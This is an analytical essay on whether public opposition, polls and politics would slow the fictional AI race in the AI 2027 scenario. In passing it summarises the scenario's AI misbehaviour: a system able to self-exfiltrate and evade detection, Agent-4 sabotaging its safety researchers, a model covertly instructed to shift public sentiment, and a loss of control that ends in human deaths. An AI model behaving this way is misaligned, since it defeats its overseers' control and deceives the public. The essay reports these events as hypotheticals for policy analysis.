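# Would public backlash slow the race depicted in AI 2027?

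## What AI 2027 says the public would do

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to 2030. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 and loses control of it, and the AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain reaches it in April 2028, and a small committee of officials and executives stays in charge.

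Some critics argue that the public would not tolerate the race AI 2027 depicts, and that accidents, lost jobs, protests and legislation would slow the companies well before the end of 2027. Backlash here means organised or widespread public opposition to AI, whether it shows in polls, protests, votes, lawsuits, local refusals or demands for law. AI 2027 already includes a fair amount of it, which any judgement of the objection has to take into account.

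The lead author of *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar and fairly accurate forecast in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable. The team worked out what would happen one period at a time, and when they reached an ending they scrapped the draft and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, according to the web edition published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended existing trends. They are less certain about 2027, when they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Nearly everything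 the public does in the scenario happens in 2027 or later.

### Why the story moves so fast

The speed comes from using AI to do AI research. Better systems do more of the research, which produces better systems faster, and AI 2027 calls the resulting acceleration an intelligence explosion. It measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half, computing power, keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

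In March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that does the work of the best human programmer in AI research but is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. It has a system that beats people at every part of AI research in August, and superintelligence in December. OpenBrain names its successive systems Agent-1 to Agent-5.

| Date | Best system inside OpenBrain | Research multiplier | OpenBrain's newest public release |
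|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1-mini |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1-mini |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1-mini |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

The last column is the one relevant to backlash. For the first half of 2027, the public can use nothing from OpenBrain newer than a cheap version of a 2026 product, while research inside the company speeds up from three times the human pace to ten. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project predicts more generally that as superintelligence approaches, the public will probably not know what the best systems can do.

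### The public's part, month by month

Opposition first appears in late 2026. AI has begun to take jobs, though it has also created some, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The stock market has risen 30% that year. Many people fear that the next AI systems will take their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington.

In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing danger. Its safety team has found that the system could probably copy itself onto other servers and evade detection if it tried. AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, because OpenBrain would rather spend the time on research anyway. Using a system for a company's own work before or without releasing it publicly is called internal deployment. About 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do Chinese spies inside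 the company. China steals the system in February.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain takes care to keep the White House informed because only the executive branch could still stop it. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This matters because most of the ways angry voters might restrain a company depend on Congress or the courts.

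Secrecy also postpones the harm that would make people angry. By May the president's advisers expect human-level AI soon and wonder about an economic crisis, but they have some time before any job losses because OpenBrain has no plans to release its best systems. Meanwhile, new security rules push out employees sympathetic to AI safety because they might become whistleblowers.

The first serious push for regulation comes in July, when OpenBrain's American competitors, who have fallen behind, call for immediate rules to slow it down. They fail because the president already backs OpenBrain. The company responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its internal system. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. 25% of people approve of OpenBrain,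 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. Yet 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend.

By August the rating is falling towards −40%. The White House knows AI is unpopular but believes that stopping would let China win. So it responds to public anger with job training programmes and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and goes back to the arms race without restraining AI development.

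The large backlash comes in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo from OpenBrain's safety researchers. The memo describes signs that Agent-4, the first system to surpass every human AI researcher, is sabotaging their work. The public had not heard of Agent-4 before the leak. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. One American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem, far above the 4% that AI 2027 forecasts for 2027 where it argues that hacking by AI would stir little public reaction.

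The economic damage at this point is modest. AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024 but has also created new ones, and economists disagree about the net effect. Unemployment has risen 1% in twelve months and remains well within its historical range. The outcry therefore comes more from the leak and fear of what comes next than from mass joblessness. A critic who expects layoffs to drive the backlash already disagrees with AI 2027 about how early the layoffs arrive.

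### One committee, two votes

The White House responds to the leak by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but is now properly supervised. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to continue. A month later China, which is falling further behind and has its own safety concerns, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while the US is winning, and the president agrees. Public opposition then fades without anyone suppressing it. The economy booms over the winter, and in 2028 AI systems inside the government manage the job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced.

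In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. AI 2027 gives two causes: "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. The leak, the subpoenas and the polls are the same in both branches up to this point. If the same ten people vote in each, the outcomes differ because two members vote differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently think that pressure on this scale could tip a close decision, but they do not expect it to. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them.

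The slowdown is short. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in several dozen outside researchers and builds a more transparent system, Safer-1, with a research multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. To regain it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the rival American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. In this branch, public pressure slows the leading company, and within weeks the government acts to strengthen it.

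The public stays angry. AI tops Gallup's poll on the country's biggest problem for the first time, and Congress passes a few payments to displaced workers, modelled on the COVID cheques. But people disagree about what is wrong: some want AI shut down, some want to race faster, and some blame the government. Around Super Tuesday in March 2028, AI is the first thing on voters' minds, and most of them want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. Every presidential candidate promises some mixture of safety and winning the race with China. Superintelligence arrives in April, four months later than in the race ending. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve how people feel about AI.

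Despite the public's anger, the slowdown lasts only four months. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors spent some time trying to write a good ending with a longer pause. They could not make one seem realistic, because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to believe. Competition with China limits the slowdown to a few months, and the strength of public feeling has little effect on its length.

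### Why a bigger backlash is missing

The public does object in *AI 2027*, but critics disagree about how large the backlash would be, when it would come and what it would achieve. The AI Futures Project collected several of their views in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post from the weeks after publication. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated public discontent with AI that can hack on its own. The writer Anton Leicht listed societal backlash among three forces that would slow progress as AI grew more important. Max Harms expected less backlash than the story depicts, because he thought the public would fail to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and the companies would be better liked. The authors replied to Harms that OpenAI's approval already stood at −24 and would probably fall as people lost jobs.

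Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of forecast this is. The modal date of an event is the single most likely one. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest over the years after it. The mode is 2027, but the median may well be 2030. Forecasts of AI tend to have this lopsided shape, since many things could delay it by years and few could bring it forward by as much. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the authors' modal year. Their medians for AGI were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out. The forecasts have moved since, and the newest, from November 2026, again has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, as Wennerberg (2026)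 reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

Public unrest is one reason the median forecast differs from the date in the story. A reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project accepted that this could happen. It gave an example in which a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance. Each is unlikely on its own, so a story built from likely events leaves all three out. But if the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one probably happens, and the median takes this into account.

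Lifland conceded on AXRP that the method has a drawback. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, and the writer decides every month that it does not happen, the finished story is less eventful than it should be. Over the 32 months from publication to December 2027, a 3% monthly chance compounds to about a 62% chance of the event happening at least once. He thought the team had probably included too few such events.

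AI 2027 accepts that serious unrest might delay AI, so a critic who disagrees with it has to claim that a backlash strong enough to slow the leading companies is likely to come before AI research is largely automated.

Public backlash would slow the race only if three things happened. People would have to learn enough about what the companies are building while there is still time to act. Their concern would have to become a political priority that could compete with voters' other concerns. The resulting pressure would then have to make the leading developers slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt all three. In their scenario, the public learns of Agent-4 two months before superintelligence, only one American in five names AI as the most important problem, and the government responds first with job training and then with a committee.

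## Whether the public would learn enough in time

The AI Futures Project's main answer to the backlash objection is that the decisive work would happen inside the AI companies and would be nearly over before most people felt its effects. It expects the intelligence explosion to take about a year. In July 2025, replying to critics who think AI will spread slowly, it argued that the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and are good at using AI, so little stops them from using their newest models immediately. Hospitals and courts could take decades to adopt AI without delaying the companies' work.

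The public has little time to learn in the scenario. About five months pass between the July release of Agent-3-mini and the end of 2027, and only about two between the October leak and superintelligence. September's multiplier of 50 applies to algorithms, which account for half of progress, so AI as a whole advances about 25 times as fast as usual. At that rate, two months bring about four years of ordinary progress. If Congress spent those months on hearings, it would be asking about systems that were long out of date.

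### Paying for a year of secrecy

In his April 2025 essay *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argued that companies could not afford to work this way. Spending on chips, energy and staff has to keep growing, and he expects companies to ask soon for sums equal to a sizable part of a large country's GDP. Investors and governments will not commit that much because of a prediction or a few secret military projects. They will want to see AI changing the economy, so companies will have to sell it widely.

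Leicht also argues that decisions made by 2025 largely fixed the supply of computing power for 2027, because chip factories and power supplies take years to build. If the models are as good as AI 2027 supposes, customers will want to run them, which will leave fewer chips for research. Leicht thinks even a government set on beating China would face this tradeoff, because it would want its army to use a powerful system immediately in case China did so first.

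Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that these pressures are real but thought the intelligence explosion would be over too soon for them to matter. Companies would only have to keep investors interested for a year, and could do that with closed-door demonstrations. They cited Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. They thought companies would have more freedom to choose what to release, but did not expect development to be completely secret.

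The example is weaker than it looks because the $30 billion is what investors thought the company was worth, and they gave it much less to spend. The leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections. But Leicht's point about chips also supports *AI 2027*. If most of the computing power for 2027 is already on order, a company that stops releasing models in January will still have most of that power in December, provided it can pay its bills. Leicht's argument therefore depends on the money running short within months. The argument is hard to dispute over three or four years but much less certain over one. He concedes that it may not persuade readers who believe in an explosion driven by software.

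By 2026 the companies were relying heavily on sales. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Kokotajlo (2026) noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the AI 2027 authors, wrote that the leading companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's prediction.

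So the real companies have far more to lose by withholding products than Safe Superintelligence did. That supports Leicht's argument, although OpenBrain also keeps selling an older model. This works only as long as no competitor offers something better.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms says he thinks competition would push AI companies to release their best systems. He expects rivals to be less than two months behind the leader in January 2027. If OpenAI kept a system like Agent-2 to itself, Google DeepMind would soon be ready to release one as good, and he expects such systems to be on the market by May. Companies also need releases to attract talent and investors and to keep up their share prices. He doubts that a successful secret project would stay secret, because employees and chief executives love to talk about success.

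Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a small lead in time becomes a large one in capability. Harms's argument therefore holds only if the race stays close, while Kokotajlo and colleagues expect one company to pull away. A company far enough ahead can answer any rival's release with a cheap version of a model it no longer needs, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini.

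### How far behind the public is

Axios reported that the large AI companies work with unreleased models for weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. That delay of weeks is much shorter than OpenBrain's. This is limited evidence for Harms, because the scenario's long delays do not begin until January 2027.

A delay of a few weeks in releasing models could also come to matter much more. If AI were advancing 25 times as fast as it does today, a six-week delay would leave the public behind by almost three years of progress at today's pace. Most people would have little idea what existed, even if companies released models as promptly as they did in 2026 and didn't try to hide anything. Competition would not prevent this, because every company's releases would lag in the same way.

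People can also have access to a model without understanding where the technology is going. Axios contrasted a typical manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and does not understand the hype, with an Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day. In his MIRI essay, Harms expects the best models of summer 2027 to cost thousands of dollars a month at full strength. Most people would see only demonstrations, which companies can fake, and other demonstrations would show how stupid the models are.

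### What gets out

In 2026 insiders warned the public well before anything like Agent-4 existed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance within a decade at over 10%. By the next afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were expressing alarm.

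The whistleblower in AI 2027 comes forward much later than Coxon did, but with evidence about a particular system. Coxon's warning, as Axios describes it, was about the general danger, and Anthropic's chief executive and others had been saying similar things for years. The public learned that people inside the companies were frightened, but learned little about what those people had seen.

Outside evaluators have supplied more detail. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk.

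METR then spent 11 weeks, between August and October, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The finding reached a wide audience the day METR published it, when Scripps News carried the Associated Press story as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

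METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed this evidence on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic left the main conclusions alone. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but an outside expert who doubts the doubling still cannot check it.

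Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later.

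A four-month delay is tolerable at the pace of 2026, but in AI 2027, superintelligence arrives four months after the first system that beats people at every part of AI research. METR's 11 weeks of work alone would take longer than the time between the October leak and superintelligence. OpenAI announced inside access for outside evaluators in November, but in a fast intelligence explosion, that access would give the public useful warning only if the evaluators could publish within days of seeing something alarming.

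Even a prompt and specific disclosure might not persuade people. In his MIRI essay, Harms imagines that serious people would call the *New York Times* story about Agent-4 hyperbole, OpenBrain's public relations department would offer a different account, and the president would do something that draws attention elsewhere.

### How much time is left

A later intelligence explosion would give the public more time because more product releases, evaluations, resignations and elections would happen before AI took over the research. A slower one would lengthen the interval between the first alarm and superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the five months after the July release would become almost eight, and the two months after the leak would become three. At a fifth of that pace, which the authors thought plausible, the public would have about two years after the release and ten months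 after the leak.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, at first moved its forecasts later. In July 2025 it expected AI to begin improving itself in a continuing loop within two to ten years. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Some newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that such coverage misrepresented its views, because it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

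*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The forecasts then moved earlier. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research as a whole and is harder to build.

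| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

Kokotajlo made the April revision mainly because he had come to think that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also contained some better news for anyone hoping to organise opposition. Its revised model allowed for the training a new system needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

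Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their minds about the date because of METR's report. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of progress being that fast by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Their simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

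METR's report was the biggest single source for the newest forecast by Lifland and his colleagues, so that forecast depends heavily on an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 and that outsiders cannot fully check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they estimate how long the public has if it does nothing and are not evidence that a backlash would fail.

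If the November forecast is right, the public will learn that AI is speeding up its own development between two and fourteen months before a superhuman AI researcher exists.

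## Whether dislike of AI would become a political priority

People who dislike AI may still vote based on other issues. Net approval measures only whether people like or dislike AI. Salience, which is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, is a better guide to whether politicians will act. It is measured here by the share of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem.

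Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 250 approve of an industry, 600 disapprove and 150 are unsure. Its net approval is −35, the same as OpenBrain's in July 2027. Asked to name the country's most important problem, 590 of the 600 critics might say prices, immigration or the government, and only ten might name the industry, so its salience would be 1%. A senator who sides with the industry would then annoy 600 people but might lose only ten votes. If 200 of the critics named the industry instead, its net approval would still be −35, but the senator could lose 200 votes.

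In the autumn of 2026, AI in the United States was much closer to the first case.

### How unpopular AI has become

Americans grew more hostile to AI between 2025 and 2026. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, 39% thought AI does more harm than good and 9% thought the opposite (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll dated 30 March 2026 asked about people's own daily lives, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected the opposite.

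| What people said | Pollster | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | Gallup | 73% | 79% |
| They trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% | 27% |

Gallup's figure of 39% is probably lower than Quinnipiac's 55% partly because the polls offered different answers. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Quinnipiac reported no such middle group. Someone who thinks the harm and good balance out is unlikely to put AI ahead of inflation when voting, so Gallup's figure is a better estimate of how many people firmly oppose AI.

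The change in attitudes since 2025 has returned national opinion to its 2023 level, when 40% of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. Attitudes had improved for two years before worsening again by 2026. Young adults' views have shifted much more. Among people aged 18 to 29, 47% now see more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and 41% do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. Republicans remain the most trusting political group, but their trust also fell the most, from 41% to 35%.

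In his MIRI essay, Max Harms is puzzled that OpenBrain's approval rating is so low in December 2027, because he expects AI companies and their models to be better at public relations. He expects the rating to turn positive in 2028, when systems as capable as Agent-5 start using superhuman persuasion. He thinks most people would by then regard AI as extremely important, but more as a solution than as a problem, and that the remaining opponents would keep quiet for fear of being shunned.

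In their spring 2025 reply to Harms, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited a rating of −24 for OpenAI without naming the poll, which makes the figure hard to compare with later surveys. Opinion has since moved in the direction they expected. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting good from AI minus the share expecting harm fell from −6 to −21 in eleven months. The same fall would have taken OpenAI's rating from −24 to −39, already below the scenario's figure for July 2027. This is only a rough guide, since a person can fear AI and still like the company whose chatbot helps them at work.

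The −24 figure does not refute Harms's prediction for 2028, because he ties it to systems that nobody has built yet. In the race ending of AI 2027, people in 2028 are happy to let AI replace them at work, which largely matches his prediction. Harms disagrees with Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly about 2027, and polls so far support their forecast.

Harms also predicts that by July 2027 most people will have found a clever excuse for believing either that AI will never be any good or that powerful AI will not change anything. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Gallup found that Americans still rate AI below people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice, although fewer do so now. But 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% said it was developing more slowly. Among people aged 45 to 59, 84% expect AI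 to reduce the number of jobs. Many Americans evidently doubt what AI can do today but still expect it to put people out of work within ten years.

### The dispute over 4%

Philip, the host of AI Explained, objected that AI able to hack on its own would anger the public more than AI 2027 depicts. In the scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers by February 2027, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once.

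Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by their forecast that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, because they expected the most frightening capabilities to stay secret and because the poll is hard to move even for problems that worry a lot of people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and they doubted that AI that can hack would cause more than four times as much concern.

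The 4% does not appear in the scenario's month-by-month narrative, in which 20% of Americans name AI in October 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not explain how both figures could be right. Both could be right if the 4% described the months before the leak, when the public had not heard of the most dangerous systems, and the 20% described the months after it. That reading fits their argument about secrecy, but they gave the 4% for 2027 without naming a month, so the two forecasts conflict as written.

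Secrecy also explains part of the disagreement with Philip. A hacking system that stays on OpenBrain's servers gives voters nothing to react to. If such a system emptied bank accounts or shut down hospitals, Philip would have a much stronger case. The comparison with climate change would then be poor, because climate change causes damage slowly and people have worried about it for decades.

### How far the poll can move

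Gallup's *Most Important Problem* data support the authors on long-running worries. Between March and September 2026, no more than 1% of respondents named climate change and other environmental problems. Even war in the Middle East stayed between 3% and 8%.

By contrast, the poll moves a long way when a problem causes people to lose their jobs or savings. In September 2007, 25% of Americans named an economic problem. The figure rose to 61% by April 2008 and 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

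By that comparison, the rise in the scenario's October looks ambitious. Going from 4% to 20% is a rise of 16 points, and mentions of the economy rose by 17 points between early September and mid-November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. The leaked memo about Agent-4 would have to shift opinion about as much as the crisis did in those two months, while unemployment is still within its normal range.

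Fear can also change which problems people mention. Mentions of economic problems fell from 39% to 20% between 7 September and 11 October 2001, presumably because the 11 September attacks took over people's attention. A frightening event can therefore change the country's priorities within weeks, even if most people haven't lost any money. But everyone could see what had happened in 2001, whereas the Agent-4 memo describes suspicious test results inside a company, and the company would dispute them.

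The same history also shows a difficulty for anyone organising opposition. A war or recession that began in the autumn of 2027 could push AI down the list of political priorities just as quickly.

### What voters named in 2026

In its survey of 1–19 July, Gallup (2026) asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offered no list of answers, so people had to think of AI themselves. They could name more than one problem (the September answers add up to 133%), so people who named AI could also name prices.

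Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest is the advancement of computers and technology, which 1% of respondents named in both August and September 2026. In four of the previous five months, the share was below 0.5%. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration.

Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may have answered "unemployment" instead. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the total would be about 2%. Almost four in five Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, but hardly any consider AI the main problem now. Much as with climate change, people can worry about AI for years while they vote on more immediate issues.

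If layoffs do come, the poll may still understate AI's part in them. A programmer who loses her job to an AI system could reasonably tell Gallup that the problem is jobs or the economy. Politicians reading those answers would probably offer money and retraining, as the White House does in AI 2027, and neither would slow AI research.

If 20% of people had named AI, as in the scenario, it would have come second on Gallup's September 2026 list, with twice as many mentions as immigration, and politicians could not have ignored it. Harms took the 20% to mean that the vast majority of people still did not take AI seriously. But people can take an issue seriously without naming it in the poll. Only 13% named the cost of living that month, though far more people took inflation seriously.

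AI would not have come first, however. In its slowdown ending, AI 2027 has AI top the poll with 20%. For that, complaints about the government would have to fall by more than a third from their September 2026 level. This seems unlikely in the weeks after the public learns that officials had been backing a company whose AI was out of control. A good deal of anger about AI might even be counted under Gallup's government category.

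An issue with a low score can still matter politically. In the same September poll, abortion got 1%, guns less than 1% and health care 3%, and American politicians fight over all three. A small group of single-issue voters or a well-organised campaign can have more influence than a large majority with a mild opinion. At 1%, AI could already matter in some places and to some candidates.

### AI in the midterm elections

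AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Candidates in both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. WilmerHale expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda. But Transformer, which covers AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had probably not decided many contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. Still, the campaign groups that support AI safety did well, and the industry's own groups did badly.

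Politicians therefore began to treat AI as a priority before most voters did. They may have been responding to the campaign groups, or expecting the issue to grow. Either would help explain why AI featured in so many campaigns two months after only 1% of Americans named technology as the main problem.

The campaigns also presented AI mostly through concerns that voters already had. Electricity bills are part of the cost of living, which 13% named in September. Parents were worried about chatbots before the election and could vote on that worry without believing in superintelligence. These concerns reach more voters than the fear of losing control of AI would, but they are also easier to satisfy. A government can subsidise electricity and restrict what chatbots say to children while the leading companies keep automating their research. In AI 2027, by contrast, the outcry in October is about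 Agent-4 itself, and many legislators want to stop AI altogether.

Chris McGuire, who studies emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He acknowledges that most Americans would find this absurd, since AI played no part in the 2024 election. But he argues that AI is already very unpopular, though it has only just begun to affect daily life, and that its disruptive effects will arrive sooner than most people think.

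On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* asks how many will name either as the most important problem in January 2028. The estimate was 11.7% when 96 people had made forecasts and 19.3% when 136 had. The later figure is almost exactly what AI 2027 depicts for October 2027. Forecasters who expected a lower figure pointed out that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years, and that even the biggest issues score low although people can name several.

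To reach 19% by January 2028, the figure would have to rise nineteenfold in the sixteen months after September 2026. That is possible if AI causes a visible disaster or large layoffs in 2027, and the poll result changed much more in about the same time during the financial crisis. But Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If they are right, one will have existed for at least ten months when Americans vote for president and Congress in November 2028.

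## Whether political pressure would slow the leading developers

Even if AI became one of voters' main concerns, someone would still have to make the companies slow down. Leicht expects politicians to do it, and to act more forcefully the faster AI advances. He calls AI progress "homeostatic", meaning self-regulating, because rapid change frightens and hurts more people at once, and their resistance slows it.

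He compares the automation of weaving with that of farming. Weaving changed suddenly, and craftsmen whose skills had lost their value joined violent uprisings. Farming changed slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work, so the backlash was milder. An intelligence explosion lasting a year would be more sudden than either. The comparison is good evidence that faster automation makes people angrier, but weaker evidence that their anger slows it. In the 1810s the British government sent troops against workers who broke machinery, and mill owners kept installing power looms.

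### Whether a president would give way

In AI 2027, the president ignores calls for regulation for fear of losing to China. Leicht thinks this misreads politicians, and the Trump administration in particular. The administration promised to protect jobs, so he considers a crackdown extremely likely once AI threatens jobs. If the president refused, the Democratic candidate in 2028 or a state government could win support by regulating AI.

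So far the president has mostly sided with the industry. In December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to stop states from imposing their own limits on AI, although elections the month before had shown signs of a backlash, as Fortune (2025) reported. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) cited a poll in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. Congress had almost unanimously rejected an earlier attempt to block state rules. Fear of losing elections did not lead to a crackdown either. According to TechRadar, Republicans worried that opposition to AI could cost them the Ohio Senate race and asked AI companies for help.

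These events count against Leicht's prediction, but not conclusively, because it is about what a president would do after AI had taken many people's jobs. He may also be right that the president's opponents will take up the issue. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though any law they pass would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

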